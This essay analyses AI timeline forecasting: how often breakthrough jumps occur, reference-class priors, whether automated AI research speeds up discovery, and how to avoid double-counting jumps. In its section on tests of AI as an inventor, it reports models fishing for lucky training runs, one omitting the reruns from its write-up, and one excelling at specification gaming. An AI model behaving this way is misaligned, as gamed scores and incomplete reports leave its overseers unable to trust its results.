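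Anyone following the speed and range of airplanes could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, since missile speeds had been rising faster than airplane speeds before missiles could reach another continent. In AI, forecasters could watch for methods that still perform worse than the standard one but improve faster as compute grows. They would miss these methods if they followed only the best models' scores.

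A later version of the threshold argument appears in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Steady trends often continue for another year or two, but it is much harder to know which point on a trend line will bring an important change in the real world.

The other main reply to Christiano is that a valuable idea can go unnoticed until a small group finds it. Christiano agreed that this happens, but mostly with inventions that are worth little at first. Early airplanes had little commercial value, so few people competed with the Wright brothers. When an advance would be worth billions, many people look for it, and it usually takes a lot of work to improve much on what they have found. Yudkowsky doubted that adding people helps this much, because core research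 teams often don't work well with more than about 50 members.

The size of today's AI industry supports Christiano's view, since thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for better methods. But most of them are improving the same kind of model. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a different learning algorithm, that algorithm could get little attention until it starts to work.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considered a related argument that if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, researchers might find it in a single step and make a great deal of progress at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It found no convincing reason to expect more of a jump from AGI than from other technologies. But it had verified only about five discontinuities by then. After the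 full count, Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

### From a count to a probability

To turn past jumps into a forecast, the simplest assumption is that they arrive independently at a constant average rate of r per year. Divide the next T years into n short periods, so that each has a chance of about rT/n of containing a jump. The chance of getting through every period without one is (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rT) as the periods get shorter. The chance of at least one jump is then

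P = 1 − e^(−rT)

If r is 0.1, or one jump every ten years on average, the chance is 39% over five years and 63% over ten.

The rate r is harder to estimate. If the Transformer and reasoning models were both jumps, there were two in the 11 years from 2016 to 2026, or 0.18 a year. But a true rate half or twice as high could easily have produced two jumps, so a forecaster should average over the possible rates instead of choosing one.

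The average depends on what the forecaster believed before counting. A common choice for someone who knows almost nothing is the Jeffreys prior, which here gives each rate a starting weight proportional to 1/√r. The forecaster then gives more weight to the rates that best predict the observed number of jumps. After k jumps in t years, the mean rate is

(k + 1/2) / t

The prior has the same effect on the mean as seeing an extra half a jump. With two jumps in 11 years, the mean is 2.5/11, or 0.23 a year. The 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.50, or from about one jump every 20 years to one every two years. The chance of a jump in the next five years is 23% at the low end of this interval and 92% at the high end. Averaged over all the rates, it is

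1 − (t / (t + T))^(k + 1/2) = 1 − (11/16)^2.5 = 61%

Using the mean rate of 0.23 in the first formula would give 68%, which is too high. A rate above the mean raises the chance of a jump by less than a rate equally far below the mean lowers it, because the chance levels off as it approaches 100%.

What the forecaster decides to count also makes a large difference:

| Jumps counted | Period | Mean rate per year | Average five-year chance |
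|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and reasoning models | 2016–2026 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Transformer and reasoning models | 2012–2026 | 0.17 | 51% |
| Transformer only | 2016–2026 | 0.14 | 43% |
| None | 2016–2026 | 0.05 | 17% |

There are good arguments for the lower figures. The 11-year period starts just before the Transformer, which makes jumps look more frequent than they would over a longer period. Reasoning models count as a jump only if the drift before them was slow. Even with no jumps in the 11 years, the chance of a jump in the next five years would be 17%, because a fairly high rate could still produce 11 years without one. This figure depends heavily on the prior.

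The rate might not be constant either. Far more people work on AI than in 2016, and AI now does some of the research, so discoveries could come more often. But researchers may already have found the easiest ones.

### Discoveries that have never happened

The 61% covers any jump about as large as the one from reasoning models. It isn't the chance that AI will suddenly learn from as little data as people do, or that researchers will understand networks well enough to redesign them. Neither has happened yet, so we can't estimate how likely they are by counting past cases.

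Davidson (2021) faced the same problem when estimating the chance of AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. One approach is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every year since AI research began in 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. But the same rule would have implied an absurd 50% chance of building AGI in the first year of research.

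Davidson replaced this 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", based on how long other difficult goals had taken:

| Reference class | First-trial probability for one year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | about 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
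| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

Davidson thought the first class was most relevant, but called all of these arguments fairly weak and chose 1/300. With Davidson's preferred settings, a first-trial probability of 1/X falls to 1/(X + n) after n years without AGI. After 64 such years, 1/300 has fallen only to 1/364, because someone who expects a task to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. This gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

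Research effort and compute were growing quickly, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in one of them as a trial. This raised the result to 8% for research effort and 15% for compute. Davidson's overall estimate, which also allowed for the possibility that AGI can't be built, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The same method applies to a single discovery, such as AI that needs as little data as people do. For illustration, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 failed years since 1956 give a chance of about 1.3% over the next five years. The optimistic 1/50 gives 4%, or about 7% if we start counting in 2012 on the grounds that earlier researchers had little hope of success. Counting research effort instead of years about doubled Davidson's central estimate for AGI. Doubling these figures would still keep them all below the 17% for a jump of any kind, though counting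 compute could raise the highest above it.

Reference classes can also lower the estimate for jumps in general. Suppose a forecaster initially expected one jump every 50 years, and was about as unsure of this as Davidson was about AGI. Seeing two jumps in 11 years would raise the mean rate to about 0.05 a year, which gives a 21% chance of at least one more jump in the next five years. However, the forecaster's initial estimate implied only a 3% chance of two or more jumps in 11 years. If both discoveries really were jumps, the initial rate was probably too low.

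Davidson's method leaves out how close AI already is to the goal. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) says this weakness makes the estimated near-term chance of AGI too high, because AI was then far from AGI. Now that models can do much of the work at AI companies, the same omission probably makes the estimate too low. It is less clear whether it makes the estimate for sample efficiency too high or too low, because models have improved so much without learning from much less training data.

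### What AI researchers expect

In a survey of 475 researchers published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, TechSpot reports. According to The Decoder, 67% of respondents worked in academia. The project's panel of 24 researchers identified several weaknesses in current approaches, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning.

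Fortune (2025) contrasts the survey with more optimistic statements by two company leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AGI could come as early as 2026. Both had a commercial interest in that view, but they also knew about unpublished results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with most of the respondents.

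The survey is now weak evidence about what AI is missing. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and models have since learned to improve with practice within a session. It is also hard to say what counts as a current approach. *AGI, ASI, A*I* points out that when GPT-4 came out, some people thought AI needed something more, and that reasoning models and better use of tools followed. Those people may have been right, but the new methods still arrived within a couple of years, so someone can believe that AI needs new methods and also expect AGI soon.

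People inside the companies have been unsure too. In the same article, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says "it's hard to know what we need". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says about half of the company's effort goes into scaling, which leaves a lot for other research.

The AAAI question covered whether new methods are needed but not how soon they will come. The 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss allows an indirect estimate. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 24 years away. If, purely for illustration, one missing discovery were the only obstacle and could arrive at any time at a constant rate, a median wait of 24 years would mean a rate of 0.029 a year, or a 13% chance in five years. If such machines also needed more compute or several years of engineering after the discovery, the discovery would have to come sooner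 to keep the same median date, so the rate would be higher.

However, these answers are unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that changing the wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The median for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 between one survey and the next.

### Allowing for methods that fail at scale

A method that looks like a jump in a small experiment may lose its advantage in a large training run. This happened with the rule Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues cite later researchers who traced the rule's error partly to the small models in the experiments. Kaplan's team had also left some parameters out of its count and used the same warm-up period (the early stage of training, when the learning rate rises) for models of every size.

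The rule worked about as well as its replacement within the range Kaplan's team tested, so more tests at that scale would probably not have revealed the problem.

Forecasters should allow for the chance that a promising small-scale result fails in this way. Suppose researchers announce one apparent jump a year, and one in ten still works at scale. Real jumps then occur at an average rate of 0.1 a year, which gives a 39% chance of at least one in five years. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows what share of such results hold at scale, and companies rarely publish their failures.

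The estimate of 0.23 jumps a year counts only methods that had already worked at scale, so it doesn't need this discount. Applying a one-in-ten survival rate to it would count the same failures twice and cut the five-year chance from 61% to about 11%.

Small tests can also miss a jump, because some methods beat others only with a lot of compute. If researchers have dropped such methods, jumps have been rarer than they could have been, and companies might find more by testing more ideas in large training runs.

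## Whether automated research makes jumps more likely

The estimate of a 61% chance of a jump in five years assumes that jumps arrive at a constant rate, but AI is quickly changing how much research companies can do. AI systems that search for methods on their own could raise the rate, while the limited supply of chips for testing ideas could keep it low.

### Labor, compute and ideas that get harder to find

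Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × X^0.45

L is research labor, whether human or AI, and X is the compute available for experiments. With the same compute, ten times as much labor makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. A company would need 66 times as much labor to make progress ten times as fast without more compute. If the rate of jumps is proportional to the overall rate of progress, tenfold labor would raise it from 0.1 a year to 0.35.

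In July, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's research as a whole would go twice as fast once AI made its researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which is also what the formula gives. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that Anthropic now needs a labor speedup of about 10 times to double the overall pace of capabilities improvement. Part of that improvement comes from growth in training compute, which AI doesn't speed up, so software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so the labor speedup has to be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's guess is higher still because the remaining improvements are harder to find after several months at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times with their internal models.

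Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI than METR does, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Allowing for this cuts AI's share from METR's 80% to below 50%. If so, AI research will depend even more on compute, which is harder to copy than an AI researcher.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

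Faster research doesn't necessarily mean more jumps. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. That would mean AI mainly speeds up gradual progress. But Anthropic also said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, so AI may be starting to do more than incremental work.

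### Tests of AI as an inventor

Epoch AI has directly tested whether AI can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new way to train a model after pretraining. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

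Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from older methods. According to Owen's full report of the same name (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is too little to count as an improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

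Newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several bad results. None of them matched the original, so AI struggles to make a known idea work, not just to come up with one.

SDPO is a useful method but a much smaller advance than a jump. If models can't yet invent something of that size without human help, they probably do little on their own to make jumps more frequent. This is only one task, though, and a leading company could run many more attempts, with people choosing which to pursue.

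Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended research in July 2026. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. Still, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual benchmarks can't test this kind of research, because they cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

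AI does much better on those tasks. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one piece of code for AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task thought the system used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but executed it better. According to the same article, people made deeper changes, such as the optimizer Muon, which cut the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun by 21%. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a new record on another speed test, in which the goal is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, and was also the best at exploiting loopholes.

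Forecasters expected open-ended research to matter more than short tasks. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20.5% if AI outperformed people on open-ended projects lasting a month, and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) put it at 18%. Success on day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little. Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace while AI still fails at much shorter open-ended projects, so a large acceleration apparently doesn't require AI that can invent methods on its own.

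### Why proofs are easier to find than training methods

AI has made major discoveries in mathematics over the same period. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had given as an example of a well-hidden answer. Earlier that year, AI helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is quick to check, but that a brute-force search would probably have missed it.

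AI is well suited to mathematics because a mathematician can let a model make thousands of attempts and discard the failures with little effort, especially when a computer can check the proofs. A correct proof also stays correct, whereas a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

The cost of checking ideas can matter more than the cost of coming up with them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one idea in 1,000 works. If each idea costs $1 to produce and check, a success costs about $1,000. If each needs 3,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, a success costs about $6 million, which a leading company can easily afford. But if each test has to be 1,000 times larger, a success costs about $6 billion.

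Random variation makes the search even harder. If one useless method in 20 looks good by chance, testing those 1,000 ideas produces about 50 false successes and one real success. An agent that reruns its experiments until one looks good by chance will add more false successes.

Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing problems with a clear score. Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. The score is the share of its potential improvement that the strong model achieves. Anthropic notes that most alignment research has no such score.

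Sample efficiency can be scored by the loss a method reaches on a fixed set of text. It is much harder to score whether an explanation of a network will lead to a better design. Automated search should therefore speed up the discovery of sample-efficient methods more than it speeds up interpretability-driven design.

### Finding a better learner inside a data center

Tom Davidson expects automated research to find a learner that needs no more data than people do. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he accepts that current methods would need millions of examples of every job. But AI might first become extremely good at AI research, using only digital tasks inside a data center, and then design a better learner. Collecting enough examples would then be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300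 years of experience of that job.

This plan depends on a learner developed on digital tasks also working elsewhere. Davidson points out that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks but learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images and robots. A company could test for transfer by developing a learner on programming and mathematics, then trying it on video games or accounting software.

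This argument strongly supports the claim that such a learner would be widely useful, but gives weaker support to the claim that AI would find it. Davidson lists four routes: better training algorithms, better learning within a session, synthetic data, and a large parallel search for new paradigms. Davidson is unsure about training algorithms because nobody knows how much their sample efficiency has improved. If it has barely improved in ten years, fitting another ten years of similar progress into one year won't help much. Learning within a session looks more promising, given how quickly models improved on EBR-bench. Davidson thinks this route would probably need models to keep something like thoughts in their context, rather than only words.

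New methods also come with what Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it yet. A model might therefore match human researchers on the methods it learned from people but fall behind them on a method it has just invented.

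AI could write the missing material itself, but Davidson expects this to take far more than a few papers. Epoch's test fits that view, since Fable 5 didn't match SDPO even when given the text of the SDPO paper. The tax should be highest for the most unfamiliar methods, so companies have a reason to prefer small changes over the kind of discovery that causes a jump.

Improving the data will also get harder. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says better data may account for most software progress. Developers have often improved data by filtering out bad text or paying experts for good examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create examples better than any that exist. Davidson thinks this is possible, since people already set problems that are harder to solve than to check.

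Davidson expects these two obstacles to slow each stage of progress by a similar amount, so progress could still accelerate. Davidson would be surprised if they more than doubled the time progress takes. These are judgments, since nobody has measured either effect. Davidson also thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers decide what to try.

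### Skills that need real practice

Reed calls the likely result of isolated self-improvement a "Goodhart Singularity". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. AI that improved itself against benchmarks in a data center might appear to approach superintelligence without getting much better at anything else. Reed cites evidence that human programmers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

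Simulations might not help, because some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until someone sells it. An AI could practice selling in a simulated market, but it would learn from its own guesses about the customers.

Davidson agrees that AI will need real examples to learn most jobs, and expects it to get them within about a year in competitive industries. This may be optimistic, because many companies now choose AI providers that promise not to train on their data. The deeper disagreement is over whether AI can develop the learner before it has access to a wide range of real work. Davidson's examples of transfer suggest it can. But Epoch's agents gamed their score even in machine learning, where AI companies have all the real problems they need. Reed is therefore right to worry about how AI researchers would judge their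 own progress.

Reed's objection matters less for the Automated Coder, because a learner developed entirely on code and mathematics might be enough.

### Methods that only work at large scale

Some jumps may require large experiments. Take the illustrative method whose advantage grows as the fourth root of compute. Suppose a company can use 10^27 operations to test ideas, and AI supplies as many ideas as the company wants.

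| Operations per test | Number of tests | How the new method looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10 million | about 3 times worse |
| 10^23 | 10,000 | 1.8 times better |
| 10^26 | 10 | 10 times better |

The company can afford only ten of the tests that show the method's full advantage, and having more AI researchers doesn't change that.

A good researcher could get around part of the problem by testing the method at two small scales. The method looks ten times worse than the old one at 10^18 operations but only about three times worse at 10^20, so it is clearly catching up. Extrapolating to 10^26 would still be risky, as it was with the 2020 rule for dividing compute. The company would therefore need some larger runs, but only for the few methods that were catching up.

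Davidson thinks scale-dependence could very plausibly stop AI research from accelerating itself. Whether research accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of research takes less time than the last when efficiency doubles more than once, and more time when it doubles less than once. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

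But past efficiency gains came while training compute was growing quickly. If efficiency would have improved only half as fast with constant compute, the number of doublings would also be halved. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, which no longer implies acceleration.

### A rate that rises with capability

When the arrival rate changes over time, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of jumps, found by adding up the rate over the whole period. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 a year and doubles each time effective compute rises a hundredfold, which happens about every 22 months in the illustrative baseline.

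| Chance of at least one jump within | Constant rate | Rising rate, compute growing 4-fold a year | Rising rate, compute growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 3 years | 26% | 43% | 35% |
| 5 years | 39% | 77% | 60% |

The rising rate barely changes the chance of a jump in the first year, so a forecaster couldn't tell from recent experience which assumption was right. By the fifth year, it nearly doubles the chance.

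Suppose each jump is a hundredfold gain that takes 18 months to put into use. The baseline date is 5.6 years away, so only a discovery within about 4.1 years would bring it forward. With the constant rate, the chance of such a discovery is 33%, which is too low to change the median date. With the rising rate, the chance is 61%, and the median date moves to 4.9 years away.

These assumptions also make the scaling forecast and the chance of a breakthrough depend on each other. If compute grows more slowly, the ordinary trend takes longer and jumps become less likely, so a forecaster can't count on a breakthrough to make up for a shortage of chips. A hundredfold jump would double the rate at which jumps arrive, making a second one more likely soon after the first.

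Automation could also make jumps matter less. Suppose AI doubles the yearly growth of software efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude, but doesn't change how often jumps arrive. The baseline date is then 3.9 years away, and a jump has to come within 2.4 years to affect it. At 0.1 jumps a year, the chance of this falls from 33% to 21%. Cotra notes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would leave hardly any time for a new method to matter.

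The evidence so far suggests that AI is speeding up gradual progress much more than it is producing jumps. But Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done, and they plan to expand and repeat the test. If a model matches a method like SDPO without having seen it, forecasters should take much more seriously the possibility that jumps are becoming more frequent.

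## How to weight possible jumps in a forecast

Long-run estimates of software progress in AI already include the Transformer, and some recent ones include reasoning models. A forecaster who adds future sudden advances of similar size to that trend therefore counts them twice.

The correction for jumps depends on the starting estimate. The experiment on yearly recipes and datasets found 1.57-fold progress a year but left out both discoveries, so a forecaster who starts from that figure should add jumps. The threefold rate in the illustrative baseline already includes past jumps, so a forecaster who uses it has to remove them before adding future ones.

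The mistake is harder to spot in a complicated forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 AXRP interview, Lifland explains that the AI Futures Model starts its simulation in about 2012 or 2015 and uses the historical record to estimate how much research each gain in efficiency takes. The model has no separate event for a discovery, but its rate of progress partly reflects past discoveries.

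A forecaster can also count one discovery twice. If a new way of learning lets AI reach a milestone with a hundredth of the effective compute, the forecaster can either multiply software efficiency by 100 or divide the compute requirement by 100. Doing both would move the milestone 3.7 years earlier in the illustrative baseline, instead of 1.9.

### Splitting the trend into drift and jumps

In the illustrative baseline, software efficiency grows by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose 0.28 of this is drift (about 1.9-fold a year) and the rest comes from hundredfold jumps arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year. Each jump adds 2 orders of magnitude, so jumps add 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 orders a year on average, or 42% of software progress. This is within the 30% to 60% assumed from the historical record.

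Compute adds another 0.60 orders a year, so effective compute grows by 0.88 orders in a year without a jump. The time needed to cover the 6 orders depends on how many jumps arrive:

- With no jump, it takes 6 / 0.88 = 6.8 years.
- With one jump, it takes 4 / 0.88 = just under 4.6 years, or until the jump arrives if that is later.
- With two jumps, it takes 2 / 0.88 = 2.3 years, or until the second jump arrives if that is later.

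The chance of at least one jump within 4.6 years is 1 − e^(−0.46), or 37%, so this is also the chance of meeting the requirement by then. Under the smooth baseline, that chance was zero, because the date was exactly 5.6 years away.

The median still moves later, from 5.6 years to 6.8. The chance of a jump within 6.8 years is 49%, so in slightly more than half of possible futures, all progress up to that point comes from drift. The mean date barely changes, at 5.7 years. Part of the progress that the baseline spread evenly over every year now comes from rare jumps, and a typical six-year period contains fewer of them than average.

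Double counting jumps would hide this. If the forecaster kept the full trend of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and added the same jumps, the median would stay at 5.6 years, and the chance of meeting the requirement within 3.7 years would be 31%. If the forecaster first removes past jumps from the trend, that chance is 5%.

### When a breakthrough is required

So far, we have assumed that enough effective compute will eventually produce the capability, so a breakthrough would help but isn't necessary. But if Byrnes is right that language models will never reach AGI, then AGI will require a new learning algorithm, not just more compute. Someone unsure which is true can average the two forecasts, weighting each by how likely they think it is.

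Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a breakthrough is required, and that it would be one of the same hundredfold jumps, arriving at the same average rate of 0.1 a year. The chance of waiting more than ten years is e^(−1), or 37%. Multiplying by the 30% weight puts 11% of the total probability beyond ten years. The chance of waiting more than twenty years is e^(−2), or 14%, which puts 4% of the total beyond twenty years.

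| Requirement met within (illustrative) | Smooth baseline | Jumps only help | 30% weight on a jump being required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 4.6 years | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| 5.6 years | 100% | 43% | 43% |
| 7 years | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The last two columns are identical until 6.8 years because, before then, AI can meet the requirement only with a jump, even if the ordinary trend would eventually be enough. After that, AI can meet it without a jump if jumps only help, but not if one is necessary. So in this example, people can disagree completely about whether current methods are enough and still agree on the chance of success before 6.8 years.

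The weight should also depend on the milestone, rather than being a single number for "AGI". Programming has plentiful data and automatic checks, so the Automated Coder is less likely to require a breakthrough than AI that beats top experts at virtually every task.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that all jumps are the same size, that they arrive independently at a constant rate, and that developers can use them immediately. It also assumes that compute grows steadily and that the forecaster knows the requirement exactly. The table varies the size and frequency of the jumps but keeps average software progress at 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, and every row assumes that breakthroughs never slow progress.

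| Assumption (illustrative) | Median, in years | Chance within 4.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold jumps, one every 10 years | 6.8 | 37% |
| Tenfold jumps, one every 5 years | 5.7 | 23% |
| Thousandfold jumps, one every 15 years | 6.8 | 26% |
| Hundredfold jumps supply 30% of software progress | 6.4 | 28% |
| Hundredfold jumps supply 60% of software progress | 5.1 | 14% |

Small, frequent jumps give almost the same median as the smooth trend, because several usually arrive before the deadline and average out. Jumps also change the median less when the requirement is further away. If it were 12 orders of magnitude away, the standard jumps would move the median only from 11.1 years to 11.4.

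In the last row, more reliance on jumps gives an earlier median but a smaller chance of a very early date. Drift is slower, so meeting the requirement takes 5.1 years even with one jump. But jumps are also more frequent, and the chance of getting one by then is 52%, just enough to make 5.1 years the median. A slightly lower jump rate would push the median later. Because the median is this sensitive to one input, a forecaster should report the whole range of dates.

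Uncertainty about how far away the requirement is smooths out these effects. Suppose it is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8 orders of magnitude away. Without jumps, the chance of meeting it within 4.6 years is 33%, because only the shortest distance is covered by then. The standard jumps raise that chance to 48%, an increase of 15 percentage points instead of 37.

A delay between a discovery and its use in a large model doesn't necessarily lower the chance of a usable jump. If companies have been making discoveries at a steady rate and releasing them 18 months later, usable jumps still arrive at 0.1 a year, and the chance of one within 4.6 years is still 37% for an outsider who can't see what the companies are working on. If no company has an unreleased discovery today, the same delay lowers that chance to 26%.

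The most doubtful assumption is that a required breakthrough arrives as often as a helpful one. Any large gain in efficiency is helpful, but a required breakthrough may perhaps be one particular discovery. Based on the reference classes, the chance of AI that needs as little data as people do is between about 1% and 7% over the next five years. If required breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.01 a year, or about a 5% chance over five years, the same 30% weight would put 27% of the probability beyond ten years and 25% beyond twenty. These late dates become less likely if faster research raises the rate.

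### How forecasters adjust their models

Forecasters usually account for possible jumps by adjusting a model's output by hand. Lifland explains why in the AXRP interview. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but a scenario built only from each month's most likely outcome would contain too few extraordinary events. At 3% a month, the chance of at least one such event in three years is 67%.

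*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two models to forecast when AI will do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030, mostly because of an instinct that a new model probably contains unknown mistakes.

The models did contain mistakes. A month later, Lifland improved the way they handled diminishing returns to research, which moved one median 13 months later and the other 8. The first version also gave a fixed 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. Lifland replaced this with a chance that started lower and rose as horizons lengthened. This is similar to letting the arrival rate rise with capability, though it describes a change in the trend's shape instead of a discovery.

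Lifland again adjusted the forecast to later dates for the AI Futures Model of December 2025. As first published, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a median of late 2030 from the model with Lifland's settings and mid-2032 after his adjustment. The adjustment also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The main reasons were unknown errors and the possibility that a shortage of data would slow AI progress.

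Lifland was glad at the time to have moved the earlier forecast to 2030. Since then, evidence from Anthropic has led the group to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so the original models' dates now look better than the adjusted one. The adjustment may have been reasonable given what Lifland knew, but one forecast isn't enough to tell whether such adjustments usually help.

Lifland's worry that data might run short also overlaps with the chance of a jump in sample efficiency, because a model that learns from less data could remove the shortage. A forecaster who adjusts for the two separately would apply the full delay for scarce data even to futures where the jump happens.

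Kokotajlo moved the model's date from 2029 to 2030 and widened the range at both ends. The resulting forecast gave a 9% chance of extreme developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. The illustrative mixture gives only a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 24 years. That chance would be 6% if required breakthroughs arrived at a rate of 0.067 a year instead of 0.1. Kokotajlo's 6% also covers other reasons for delay, so readers can't infer from it how likely Kokotajlo thinks a missing discovery is.

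Kokotajlo doubted that AI must become more data-efficient or learn continually before it can automate most of AI research. A company could learn from its whole fleet of deployed agents, which might make up for how little a model learns from each example. Very large files of notes, frequent retraining and quickly built training environments might substitute for continual learning. Kokotajlo expected new paradigms to follow soon after research was automated.

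On this view, a breakthrough would help to automate AI research but isn't necessary for it, while later progress may require one. Forecasts for the two stages should then use different arrival rates for breakthroughs, because research would be much faster once it is automated. Epoch's test suggests that AI is still poor at inventing training methods, so automated research might take longer to produce a new paradigm than Kokotajlo expected.

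The group also has a rule of thumb, which is to expect any trend to last about as long as it already has. METR's time horizons start in 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule would have implied about six more years of that trend. Growth has been faster since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but by the same rule the faster trend would last only two or three more years from now, which is long enough to matter for a forecast of 2027 but not for one of 2035.

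### Whether brain-based forecasts set a bound

An older argument over Cotra's biological anchors also depended on the distinction between a breakthrough that helps and one that is required. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, gives Cotra's chances of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner and rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

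Yudkowsky argued that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. People can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. He argued that comparisons with the brain don't provide the missing information, because computers use computation very differently. Similarly, nobody predicts when AI will arrive from the fact that the brain runs on about 20 watts.

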